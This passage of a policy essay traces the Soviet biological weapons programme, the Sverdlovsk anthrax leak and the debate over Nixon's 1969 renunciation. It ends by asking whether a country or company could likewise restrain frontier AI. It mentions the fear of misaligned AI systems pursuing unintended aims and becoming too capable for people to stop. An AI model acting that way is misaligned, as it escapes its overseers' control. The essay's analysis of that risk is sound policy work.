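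The sources disagree slightly about when the government approved the programme. Leitenberg says the end of 1971, while Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971 and cites a secret 1971 decree that made biotechnology a military priority. The present head of Ovchinnikov's old institute dates the first of three decrees on what he calls "biosecurity" to 1973. The leadership probably made the main decision in 1971 and spent the next two or three years organising the work. In 1974 it also published a decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave Ovchinnikov's civilian colleagues the support they wanted.

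### Biopreparat and the size of the programme

The 1971 decree also created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop medicines and other civilian products but took its orders from the Defence Ministry. The cover was believable because the Soviet Union had a large, real microbiological industry. Ken Alibek, an army colonel who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, writes in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999) that he carried two identity documents, one showing his rank and the other presenting him as a civilian employee.

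Estimates of the number of sites are fairly close. Alibek and his co-author counted more than 40 in Russia and Kazakhstan. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Jonathan Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, counted five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* also gives about 50 centres, but notes that some did only part of their work for the programme.

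That makes it hard to count the programme's staff, since a technician at one of these institutes might have worked on an ordinary vaccine all week. A 2012 report in the Bangor Daily News puts the number at "tens of thousands" at the programme's peak. The American programme, by comparison, had three main sites in 1969.

The scientists wanted to use genetic methods to make disease agents more useful as weapons, for example by making infections harder to diagnose and treat. They also worked on diseases of livestock and crops. According to Leitenberg, almost every line of this research had begun in some form in the American programme before 1969. In 1990, after nearly twenty years of this work, the Soviet stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains. The military relied mainly on seven or eight reserve plants that could produce agents in large quantities if war seemed likely, as the Americans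 had once relied on Pine Bluff.

Nobody has established what the weapons were for. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States. Alibek, however, says that officers planned in 1988 to arm long-range missiles aimed at American cities. According to *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012), Leitenberg replied at a talk in Washington that engineers had worked on such a missile without success. He also said that some of Alibek's claims were right and others were not.

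### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, fell ill with anthrax. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October and later wrote of a thousand deaths. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American analysts reviewed satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. The Soviet news agency TASS answered the accusations in March 1980 with an article titled "A Germ of Lying," which said people had eaten tainted meat.

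The story was plausible, though Meselson's own investigation later proved it false. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and livestock south of the city had died of it that spring. When the CIA asked Meselson to look at its evidence, he was sceptical, partly because most of it was second-hand. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States. They described 96 patients, 64 of whom had died, and attributed all the cases to infected meat. Meselson called the account "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

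Meselson's team visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet collapse. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, explain that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. They checked the Russian government's list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate families, against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, to find out where each patient had been before falling ill.

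The team counted 66 deaths. It removed three people from the government's list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man from the autopsy notes. It also identified 11 survivors, which made 77 patients in all.

The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 people, and plotted where each had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. Sixty of these locations fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat would not have produced this linear pattern of human cases.

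Five of the patients were army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but began attending classes at a base inside it on Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April.

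They could not say what the staff there had been doing. They estimated that very little was released, so an accident during permitted vaccine research remained possible. American weapons specialists thought the release must have been much larger. Wampler and Blanton report that people involved in the Soviet programme later blamed maintenance staff for failing to replace a filter at an anthrax production plant. If so, the military was making a biological weapon four years after the treaty came into force.

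Russian officers went on denying it. In a 1998 interview, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that a single release would have killed its victims within two or three days. But the government's own list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19, and Meselson's team found that one victim fell ill about six weeks after exposure. Yevstigneyev admitted that workers there had once made samples of American biological bombs to learn how to defend against them, the same reason American officials would soon give for copying a Soviet bomb.

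The institute at Compound 19 was part of the old military programme and had been producing agents long before 1969. The West therefore learned nothing from the accident about Biopreparat, which stayed hidden for another ten years.

### The defectors, Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence specialist who helped to question him, told Congress in *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis, 2014) that Western governments had until then suffered from "nuclear blindness." He said their officials could hardly imagine a serious threat other than nuclear weapons, and assumed that having their own would deal with any threat.

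Britain and the United States protested to Moscow about the programme in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when their leaders and senior officials pressed the Soviet government to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. They also show that from November 1986 Soviet leaders had discussed destroying the stocks while keeping the rest of the programme. Kissinger's staff had considered a similar arrangement in October 1969.

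Alibek defected to the United States in 1992, in the autumn according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. By then Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president and the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak, had already told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct. He did so in February 1992, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the deaths. He banned the programme by decree, but the officers who had run it kept their jobs.

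In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement in which Russia promised access to its military biological sites. By April 1994, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1994), British and American experts had visited five sites in Russia, none of them military.

Davis blames the failure on reciprocity. The Russians had insisted from the start on visiting Western sites in return, and the State Department had agreed as a gesture of openness. The Russians then asked to see American military and commercial laboratories that they knew Washington would keep closed. When Washington refused, they could claim that it was the Americans who had something to hide. The talks ended in 1996.

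Western aid programmes opened most of the supposedly civilian institutes, where staff had moved to ordinary research. The Defence Ministry's three institutes stayed closed, so nobody outside Russia can say whether or when the offensive work ended. After Vladimir Putin came to power, the government withdrew Yeltsin's admission and claimed that the Soviet programme had always been defensive. In *The Unravelling* (2026), Leitenberg says that Russia "does not care" about the Biological Weapons Convention.

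### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

The main events around the decision happened in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | A secret decree starts the Soviet offensive programme |
| From 1965 | The FBI and the US Army feed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research |
| August 1967 | A secret decree calls for Soviet preparations to match the American programme |
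| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| After November 1969 | A double agent tells Moscow that the Americans are secretly continuing |
| 1970 or early 1971 | Ovchinnikov urges the leadership to apply genetics to weapons |
| Mid-1971 | Washington stops the false reports |
| August 1971 | The two governments submit identical draft treaties without inspections |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves the expansion |
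| April 1972 | The Soviet Union signs the treaty |

Many people in the Soviet programme thought the American renunciation was a hoax. The former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend KGB briefings, where officers said the United States was still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. The usual story was that Washington had closed its military laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and companies. Wellerstein attributes the belief to Soviet officials' assumption that the Americans would do what they themselves would have done.

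The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, complained that his August 1972 tour of former weapons buildings in the United States was superficial, but the Central Committee had already approved the expansion by then. The KGB briefings were also for staff of a programme already under way. The complaint and the briefings are good evidence of how officials justified the work, but much weaker evidence of why they began it.

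Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the truth. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces get funding, and few people could challenge its reports. Nixon's decision should have helped the Soviet generals who wanted to close their programme, because the United States had examined the same weapons and found them useless. But suspicion may still have mattered, since Smirnov could have answered that the Americans were lying. A 1970 article in an American army journal would have helped him, because it speculated about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Soviet editors rarely printed such ideas without official approval, so Soviet officers might have taken the article for American policy.

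### The false reports from Washington

American agencies gave Moscow a better reason for suspicion. Leitenberg describes an operation that the FBI and the army had run since 1965 to mislead Soviet scientists about American research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

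Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identifies one of the channels as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. Garthoff connects the false reports with a decision in January 1973 to intensify Soviet biological work, but on Leitenberg's dates the operation had ended about eighteen months earlier. The timing fits the 1971 approval better, because the reports were reaching Moscow while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were arguing for more money. Stopping the messages would not have undone the damage, and, as Wellerstein points out, nobody would have believed an American announcement that the earlier intelligence was false.

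Leitenberg and Zilinskas seem to have been unsure how much the deception mattered. Their 2012 book, as the Bangor Daily News quotes it, says the deception "may have led to" the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book, quotes them calling the operation "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it reinforced an existing belief. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers that do not mention the American reports.

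Those papers begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision, so what they leave out proves little. The interviews are better evidence, though the people interviewed were recalling events from decades earlier. The deception cannot explain why the Soviet Union had a programme in the first place, but it may have helped Smirnov to save it. If it did, the harm came from telling Moscow that the United States had not shown restraint.

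### Scientists, generals and money

The ambitions of Soviet biologists explain the timing and character of the expansion better than anything else. The programme was stagnant in the late 1960s and grew enormously after 1971, and the science had changed in between. Aleksandr Baev, a biologist who helped bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union, recalled that a paper in *Nature* on isolating bacterial genes first drew his attention to the subject. The journal published it on 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement. Soviet biologists would have wanted money for the new genetics in 1970 even if Nixon had not renounced biological weapons.

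They also had a receptive audience. Former Soviet planners told American interviewers in the early 1990s that the military tried to match almost every new American technology. In 1970 the General Staff believed the United States was ahead in strategic weapons. It was also preparing for a possible war with China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Many of the weapons scientists thought China would have been the target. If use against China was one of the programme's purposes, the Soviet Union would have had that reason to pursue it even if the United States had kept its biological weapons.

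Brezhnev may also have had a political motive, since a secret weapons programme would have reassured those at home who opposed his efforts to improve relations with Washington. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and keep building up their own forces.

Most of this account comes from Biopreparat's scientists, who saw what other scientists did but heard much less about the generals. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and knew of it only through friends. The interviews may therefore exaggerate how much a few clever biologists led the Soviet state.

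### Cheating without inspectors

By August 1971 Soviet leaders knew that the treaty would have no inspections and that they could veto any Security Council investigation. They approved the expansion a few months later, which fits the idea that they expected to break the treaty without consequences.

They were right for a long time. From the treaty's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection, the programme ran for more than fourteen years.

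Because the treaty lacked inspections, Soviet leaders could sign it and still build the weapons with little risk of being caught. That does not explain why they wanted the weapons, since the Soviet Union had run its programme for more than forty years before the treaty banned it. If the treaty had included serious inspections, they might have refused to sign and expanded the programme anyway.

A country cannot deter an enemy with weapons it denies having, so the secret programme makes little sense as a response to a feared American arsenal, except as a means of retaliation once war had begun. Zilinskas suggests that the generals hoped to gain from surprise instead, because their enemies would have no defence against weapons they did not know about.

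### Whether American restraint caused the expansion

The Soviet expansion came about two years after the renunciation, which could plausibly have led to it. If Soviet leaders believed Nixon, they might have seen a chance to become the only major power with biological weapons. Nothing in the available papers or interviews shows that they reasoned this way. This explanation also conflicts with the evidence that Soviet officials disbelieved the renunciation, since an official who thought the Americans were lying could not have expected a monopoly, but different officials may have believed different things.

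The history before 1969 suggests that American weapons would not have held the Soviet programme back. The Soviet Union had an offensive programme throughout the years that the United States had one, from 1943 to 1969. Soviet officials read American publications, copied American designs and cited American progress when they wanted more money. Had Nixon kept the programme and added genetic engineering to it, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could have made the same case to the Central Committee with real evidence instead of rumours.

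The evidence does not show that American restraint caused the Soviet programme to expand, and most of it points to causes outside Nixon's control. Nothing in it suggests that his example restrained Moscow either. In the late 1960s some Soviet generals were ready to close their programme for much the same reasons that persuaded Nixon to end his, but they lost the argument after he had renounced the weapons.

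## Whether the renunciation made the United States and the world safer

The secret Soviet programme is the main evidence against Nixon's decision. Ed Regis, who published a history of the American programme in 1999, called the renunciation naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history," because the Soviet Union and some other members of the Convention continued their offensive programmes. The facts support much of this complaint. Nixon gave up the product of twenty-five years' work and asked for nothing in return. His negotiators then had no biological weapons to trade for inspections and accepted a treaty they could not verify. For about two decades the Soviet Union had an enormous biological weapons programme while the United States had none, and for most of that time American officials did not know how large it was.

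Mark Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, sees this as part of a pattern. He writes mostly about nuclear missiles, but he quotes a 1985 report in which President Reagan listed the biological treaty among several agreements that Moscow had broken. Schneider argues that Russia later evaded the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead of leaving it, because leaving would have brought criticism and freed the United States to build the same missiles. On that reasoning, a government that can cheat in secret gets the weapon while its rival stays bound by the treaty. Violations of the biological treaty were even easier to hide, because satellites could not see inside laboratories.

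Defenders of the decision reply that the Soviet programme did not make an American one useful. A president who learned of a large Soviet biological arsenal would have wanted vaccines, detectors, better intelligence and diplomatic pressure, and the renunciation allowed all of these. Nuclear weapons deterred a large Soviet attack before and after 1969. Meselson adds that the American programme was "pioneering and legitimizing a technology" that other countries could copy fairly easily.

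Jonathan Tucker, reviewing Regis's book in Issues in Science and Technology, called the verdict "excessively harsh." He thought many more states would probably have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not made them less respectable by giving them up. Neither he nor Meselson thought the weapons harmless. Tucker and Mahan describe the biological side of the Cold War as less well known than the nuclear arms race but equally dangerous.

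Tucker defended the decision even though he considered Nixon's public reasons for it false. Large field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and none of those in the arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have caused the global epidemics that Nixon warned about. On this reading, Nixon sent other countries a misleading message that biological weapons were not worth the trouble. That might discourage a government with no programme, but not one that had run its own trials. Meselson's history gives Nixon's public reasons somewhat more support. The air force gave up its plans to use anthrax as a lethal weapon partly because scientists could not establish the lethal dose for humans, and partly because it might contaminate the ground for years.

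### Whether the United States lost a weapon it needed

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Pentagon planners drew up plans to spread incapacitating biological agents if American troops invaded Cuba. They expected about 1 per cent of the people who fell ill to die. Meselson said that a former scientific director of Fort Detrick believed this would have saved American lives. Others at the Pentagon thought it could lead to more American deaths, because Cuban soldiers who were too sick to retreat would stay in their positions and fire until they ran out of ammunition. Officials disagreed about whether the weapons would help even though Cuba was close by and could not respond in kind, and the United States was unlikely to find many better opportunities to use them.

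The 1991 Gulf War came closest to testing the Joint Chiefs' argument about deterrence. Iraq had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. President George Bush warned Saddam Hussein of the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq set fire to the oil wells but did not use its biological weapons. The warning did not prevent the oil fires, and nobody can be sure why Iraq held back its biological weapons. But Bush had overwhelming conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal behind his threat, and it is hard to see what the ability to make Iraqis ill days later would have added. Tucker notes that American veterans remembered the danger of an Iraqi biological attack as one of the most stressful parts of the war. They needed masks and vaccines, which an American stockpile of biological weapons would not have provided.

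Biological attacks inside the United States have come from individuals and small groups. In 1984 members of a religious cult contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town and sickened about 750 people. Investigators took a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, and did so only because the cult's leader called for an inquiry. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's medical laboratory at Fort Detrick, who died before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists still doubt that the case was proven. The United States could not have used biological weapons to deter or answer either attack. If the FBI was right, the greater danger in 2001 came from the defensive research that Nixon had kept.

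The Chiefs' spokesman had also worried that arms control would shrink the nuclear arsenal so far that a Soviet advantage in biological weapons would matter. That has not happened, because later treaties left the United States with more than enough nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

A better argument for the critics is that the United States lost knowledge when it stopped offensive work. Cross and Carus recall in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Frontiers in Political Science, October 2025) that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the misjudgement of the Soviet programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Scientists who were still building such weapons might have recognised the signs sooner. But in 1969, after Fort Detrick had done offensive work for 25 years, the CIA told Nixon it knew very little about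 Soviet biological weapons. It seems doubtful that a few more years of the same work would have changed this.

### Whether fewer states sought the weapons

Seth Carus, who co-wrote the Frontiers article, published a review of a century of biological weapons programmes in 2017. Paxton (2024) gives his totals in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Carus concluded that 23 of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing the weapons since 1915 had, or probably had, a programme at some point. Three had only considered one, and the other 18, about two in five of those suspected, had probably never had one.

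The Frontiers article gives figures for how many programmes were active at once.

| Period | States with active offensive programmes |
|---|---|
| Between the world wars | 7 |
| Late 1970s | 10, the highest number at any time |
| 2025 | 2 according to the US government, or 4 if Iran and China are included |

In these figures, the number of programmes peaked after Nixon had renounced the weapons and the treaty had come into force, which does not fit a simple story in which he set an example and others followed. America's allies did not need his example either, since Cross and Carus say that all the Western programmes had stopped by the end of the 1960s. The United States seems to have been one of the last Western countries to stop.

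Several governments also started programmes after 1969. Iraq signed the Convention in 1972, began research a few years later and built a serious programme from 1985, during its war with Iran. It did not ratify the Convention until 1991, and it denied having had an offensive programme until UN inspectors forced it to admit this in 1995. South Africa ratified the Convention in 1975, yet in 1981 its military set up a secret chemical and biological project under an army doctor, Wouter Basson. Rhodesia, the white-ruled state that became Zimbabwe, used biological agents against guerrillas in the 1970s.

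The later fall in numbers had causes other than the American example. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime. That explanation fits Rhodesia and South Africa well but Iraq less well. Military defeat and UN inspectors ended Iraq's biological programme in the 1990s, while Saddam Hussein remained in power until 2003.

The best reply is that the peak might have been higher than ten without the renunciation. If American scientists had spent the 1970s and 1980s applying genetic engineering to weapons, some of their methods would probably have reached other countries, as their predecessors' publications had reached Soviet scientists in the 1940s. Meselson asks how much greater the threat would be today if the programme had continued. The question is reasonable, but he names no country that wanted biological weapons and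 decided against them because of Nixon's renunciation.

The argument for renunciation in 1969 rested partly on scientists' warnings that poor countries would adopt biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Cross and Carus report that studies of nuclear and biological programmes do not support the idea that states use biological weapons as a substitute while they work towards nuclear ones. If so, the United States was trying to prevent proliferation that might never have happened.

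All these counts are uncertain, because a biological programme looks much like ordinary medical research. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people, and even large ones usually relied on plants that could start production in wartime, so an outsider would find little in storage. Cross and Carus give the example of Taiwan. Historians know much about its secret nuclear programme but have almost no details of the biological programme it may have had at the time.

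Intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated biological weapons programmes. During the Second World War the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons and had little idea of the extent of Japan's. In 2003 the American government justified its invasion of Iraq partly by describing mobile biological weapons plants that did not exist. A fall from ten programmes to two or four is large enough to suggest a real decline, but several small programmes could have escaped notice at either date.

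### Why most states have not wanted them

Cross and Carus think that states have mostly avoided biological weapons because the weapons are not very useful. Japan's attacks on China remain the only large-scale use, and the smaller attacks since then achieved little or nothing. They reason that some armies would have used the weapons if they had found them valuable. They also find that many programmes began without a clear military purpose. An influential scientist would persuade a government that germs could become weapons, and officials would look for a use later. Ovchinnikov's success with the Soviet leadership fits this description well.

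Cross and Carus accept that moral disapproval matters to some extent. It makes having the weapons more politically damaging, which is one reason governments hide them. Only the United States and Egypt have ever publicly disclosed a biological capability while they still had it. But Cross and Carus think that governments readily sign bans on weapons they see little use for, and that disapproval is not the main thing holding them back. They point out that challenges to the norms against biological weapons have grown without a matching rise in the number of programmes.

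Other writers give disapproval a larger role. Michelle Bentley, a contributor to Paxton's collection, argues that policymakers have neglected the taboo and should build it into arms control more deliberately. Tucker thought that people have an innate aversion to poison and disease, and noted that soldiers had long considered poison weapons unchivalrous and that attempts to outlaw them date back to the Middle Ages. Regis rejected this explanation and instead cited the weapons' lack of visible force, since a silent, slow disease does not make an enemy surrender immediately. Tucker answered that an invisible threat might frighten people even more.

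The rarity of biological warfare cannot settle this dispute, because states would leave the weapons unused whether they were useless or forbidden. Poor military value also does not explain why fewer states have programmes now than in the late 1970s, when ten did, because the weapons were just as slow and awkward then. Something else must have changed, whether the governments, the wars they expected to fight or their opinion of the weapons.

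Secret police and intelligence services also had different requirements from armies. Cross and Carus say that most programmes after the Second World War belonged to such services and were meant for killing individuals. A slow poison that leaves the cause of death in doubt is a poor battlefield weapon but may suit an assassin. Nixon's advisers did not address that use, so their conclusions gave the South African or Rhodesian security services little reason to stop.

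Nixon deserves less credit if Cross and Carus are right, because other governments could have decided for themselves that the weapons were not worth having. He may still have helped by announcing that the United States had reached that conclusion after twenty-five years and a great deal of money. A small state that believed him could then save itself the expense of finding out.

### Current allegations

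China's foreign ministry counted 189 members of the Convention in December 2025. In its April 2025 compliance report, which covers 2024, the State Department (2025) accused two of them, Russia and North Korea, of maintaining offensive programmes in violation of the treaty.

According to the State Department, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes. American officials point to the renovation of the military virus institute at Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and to a law that criminalises disclosing information about the old programme. In its yearly declarations under the treaty, Russia has repeatedly written "nothing new to declare" about defensive research and has never mentioned its military sites. These facts justify suspicion, but a government could also renovate a virus institute to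 make vaccines. The published report does not include the intelligence that would show Russia's purpose.

The State Department says that North Korea has had a biological capability since at least the 1960s and can genetically engineer organisms. The country joined the treaty in 1987 and said in its only declaration, in 1990, that it had nothing relevant to report.

American officials are less certain about Iran and China. They think Iran has not given up its intention to do offensive research, but they do not know whether its leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open. They are concerned about Chinese military research on toxins and say China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records China's reply that it has never had an active biological weapons programme.

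Russia, for its part, has claimed for years that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work, and in 2022 it took the claim to the Security Council without success. It renewed the claim after Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, released documents on 12 June 2026 about American funding of laboratories abroad. RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* puts the total at more than 120 laboratories, some of which study dangerous organisms. A week after the release, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), the Russian general Alexei Rtishchev said the documents supported Russia's claim, citing a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied the organisms that cause plague, anthrax and other diseases.

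The treaty allows public health laboratories to study such organisms, and neither the funding nor the map shows a hostile purpose. Fact-checkers reached similar conclusions in 15min's *JAV finansuoja laboratorijas Ukrainoje, tačiau „biologinio ginklo“ teorijoms įrodymų nėra* (Lithuanian for "The US funds laboratories in Ukraine, but there is no evidence for the 'biological weapon' theories") and in an Irish article by Raymond (2026), *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*. The American aid programme that paid for much of this work grew out of an effort to secure the remains of Soviet weapons programmes, and it also helped Kazakhstan dismantle a Soviet anthrax plant.

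A death in Russia in the autumn of 2026 showed how little one government can do to check on another. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes conflicting official accounts after an employee of a plague research institute died. Washington did not accuse Russia of making a weapon there, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to send an inspector. Knox (2026) reported on 7 October, in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, that Washington had sent a formal request for more information.

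### Whether a conditional offer would have won inspections

Nixon could have offered to destroy the American weapons only if the Soviet Union destroyed its own and let inspectors confirm it. On the critics' view of the weapons, the invented numbers used earlier for the 1969 decision were −2 for keeping them against an armed rival and 0 for renouncing them. Suppose that verified Soviet disarmament would have been worth 10 to the United States, and that *q* is the chance that Moscow would have agreed. If Moscow refused and Nixon carried out his threat to keep the weapons, the result would have been −2. The offer was therefore worth 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 12*q* − 2, which is better than the 0 from unilateral renunciation if *q* is more than one in six.

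A threat to keep the weapons would have been weak, because nearly all of Nixon's advisers considered them useless and Congress was already cutting the research budget. An advocate of bargaining could argue that a failed attempt would only have delayed the renunciation, since Nixon might have renounced the weapons even after a Soviet refusal. But Soviet leaders could have foreseen that too, which would have given them less reason to agree.

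The chance that Soviet leaders would agree was probably well below one in six in 1971, when they were about to expand a programme that depended on secrecy. Even in the 1990s, when Russia needed Western help, it kept its military biological sites closed. A critic could object that by then the West had no biological weapons to give up in return.

Two other weapons provide better evidence for bargaining over weapons instead of giving them up unilaterally. NATO began deploying new intermediate-range missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later Gorbachev agreed that both sides would eliminate all missiles of that class and admit inspectors. Chemical weapons are an even closer comparison, because Nixon decided to keep them on the day he gave up biological ones. The United States still had a chemical arsenal when governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, which, unlike the Biological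 Weapons Convention, provides for inspections.

China declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997, and by 2024 international inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections there, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States and China still disagree about whether China ever had a biological programme, and there are no international inspectors for biological weapons who could settle the matter.

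These successes came late and did not end cheating. The chemical treaty took twenty-four years from Nixon's announcement and could not be concluded until the Cold War ended. In the meantime, Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Inspectors later confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical stocks, but in 2018 Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Salisbury. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 over Russian violations. Gorbachev was also hiding the biological programme while he opened missile sites to inspectors, so his willingness to negotiate about missiles does not show that he would have negotiated about biological weapons.

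If the United States had kept its biological weapons as a bargaining chip until the late 1980s, it would have spent nearly twenty more years developing them, just as biologists were learning to alter genes. Any methods that leaked to other countries would have remained known there even after an eventual agreement.

Nixon could have given up the weapons unilaterally and still refused to sign a treaty without inspections, an option that critics of the renunciation often overlook. In 1971 Brezhnev wanted diplomatic successes to display, so an American signature had some value to him, though perhaps not enough to make him open his laboratories. Refusing would probably have meant no treaty at all, and therefore no legal ban to use against Iraq or the Soviet Union later. American officials may have been right to think a treaty without inspections was better than none, but they made that choice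 in 1971, and the 1969 renunciation did not force it on them.

### Evidence that would isolate the American example

In their introduction to his collection, Paxton and Jaime Yassif say that specialists still lack a good understanding of why states do or do not pursue biological weapons. The most useful records would come from governments that considered starting a programme after 1969 and decided against it. Carus found three countries that considered a programme without starting one, though not necessarily after Nixon's announcement. If their officials cited the American decision, that would be direct evidence for Tucker's claim. If they wrote only about cost, technical difficulty or nuclear protection, the claim would look much weaker.

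Knowing when other governments gave up their biological weapons plans would help to separate the effect of the American example from that of the treaty. A government that dropped its plans in 1970 could not have been complying with the treaty, which did not yet exist. One that stopped in 1975 might have been responding to either, while one that stopped after a revolution probably did so for other reasons.

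Historians could also compare biological with chemical weapons, since the United States renounced biological weapons but kept chemical ones. If its example had a strong effect, more states should have started chemical programmes than biological ones after 1969. The comparison would be fair only for countries that expected the two to be about equally useful. That rules out most armies, because gas works within minutes. Security services that wanted poisons for assassination would make a better test, but they are the least likely to have kept or released their files.

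The missing Soviet documents are the military intelligence reports and Central Committee papers of 1970 and 1971. They could show whether any Soviet leader believed Nixon, and whether the generals who wanted to close the Soviet programme used his decision as an argument.

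## The case for applying the same reasoning to frontier AI

Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise because his advisers thought the weapons did the United States little good, whatever Moscow did. Some people who work on AI safety think a leading country or company could reason similarly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They most fear misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, becoming too capable for people to stop.

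In its strongest form, the argument is that a government that builds a system it cannot control has not gained a useful weapon, because it cannot reliably aim the system at an enemy or call it back. Building it first also shows rivals that such a system is possible and gives them clues about how to make one. The government's nuclear and conventional forces still deter attack without it. A rival that recklessly builds an uncontrollable system endangers everyone, but building a second one does not make anyone safer. On this argument, the leading country should therefore stop without waiting for others.

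Each step has a counterpart in the debates of 1969, but the evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

### What a country or company might give up

A developer could give up all frontier training, only systems beyond a set level of capability, or only particular uses of AI. These would be very different decisions, and each has a rough equivalent in the history of biological weapons.

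| What stops | What continues | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier training | Use of existing models | Ending all military work on disease, including defence |
| Systems beyond a set capability | Weaker or narrower systems, and safety research | Nixon's decision of 1969 |
| Particular uses | Training and owning any system | The Geneva Protocol of 1925 |

A limit on AI capability would most closely resemble Nixon's decision. He gave up one category of weapon and kept vaccines, defensive research and the rest of the arsenal. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed that developers give up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and instead build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses the idea in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.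 He agrees that safer kinds of system could provide many of the benefits, but suspects that developers would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

The analogy is imperfect because Nixon's policy allowed or prohibited work according to its purpose. A limit on AI capability would apply whatever the developer intended, so enforcing it would require measuring capability rather than judging intentions.

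Bans on particular uses have wide support. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers large-scale manipulation, autonomous control of critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons, along with some capabilities and behaviours. But a ban on use alone would let every developer keep the system, as the Geneva Protocol let governments keep their stockpiles. It would also do little about a system that caused harm during training or testing, before anyone had put it to use.

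### Whether an uncontrollable system is a poor weapon

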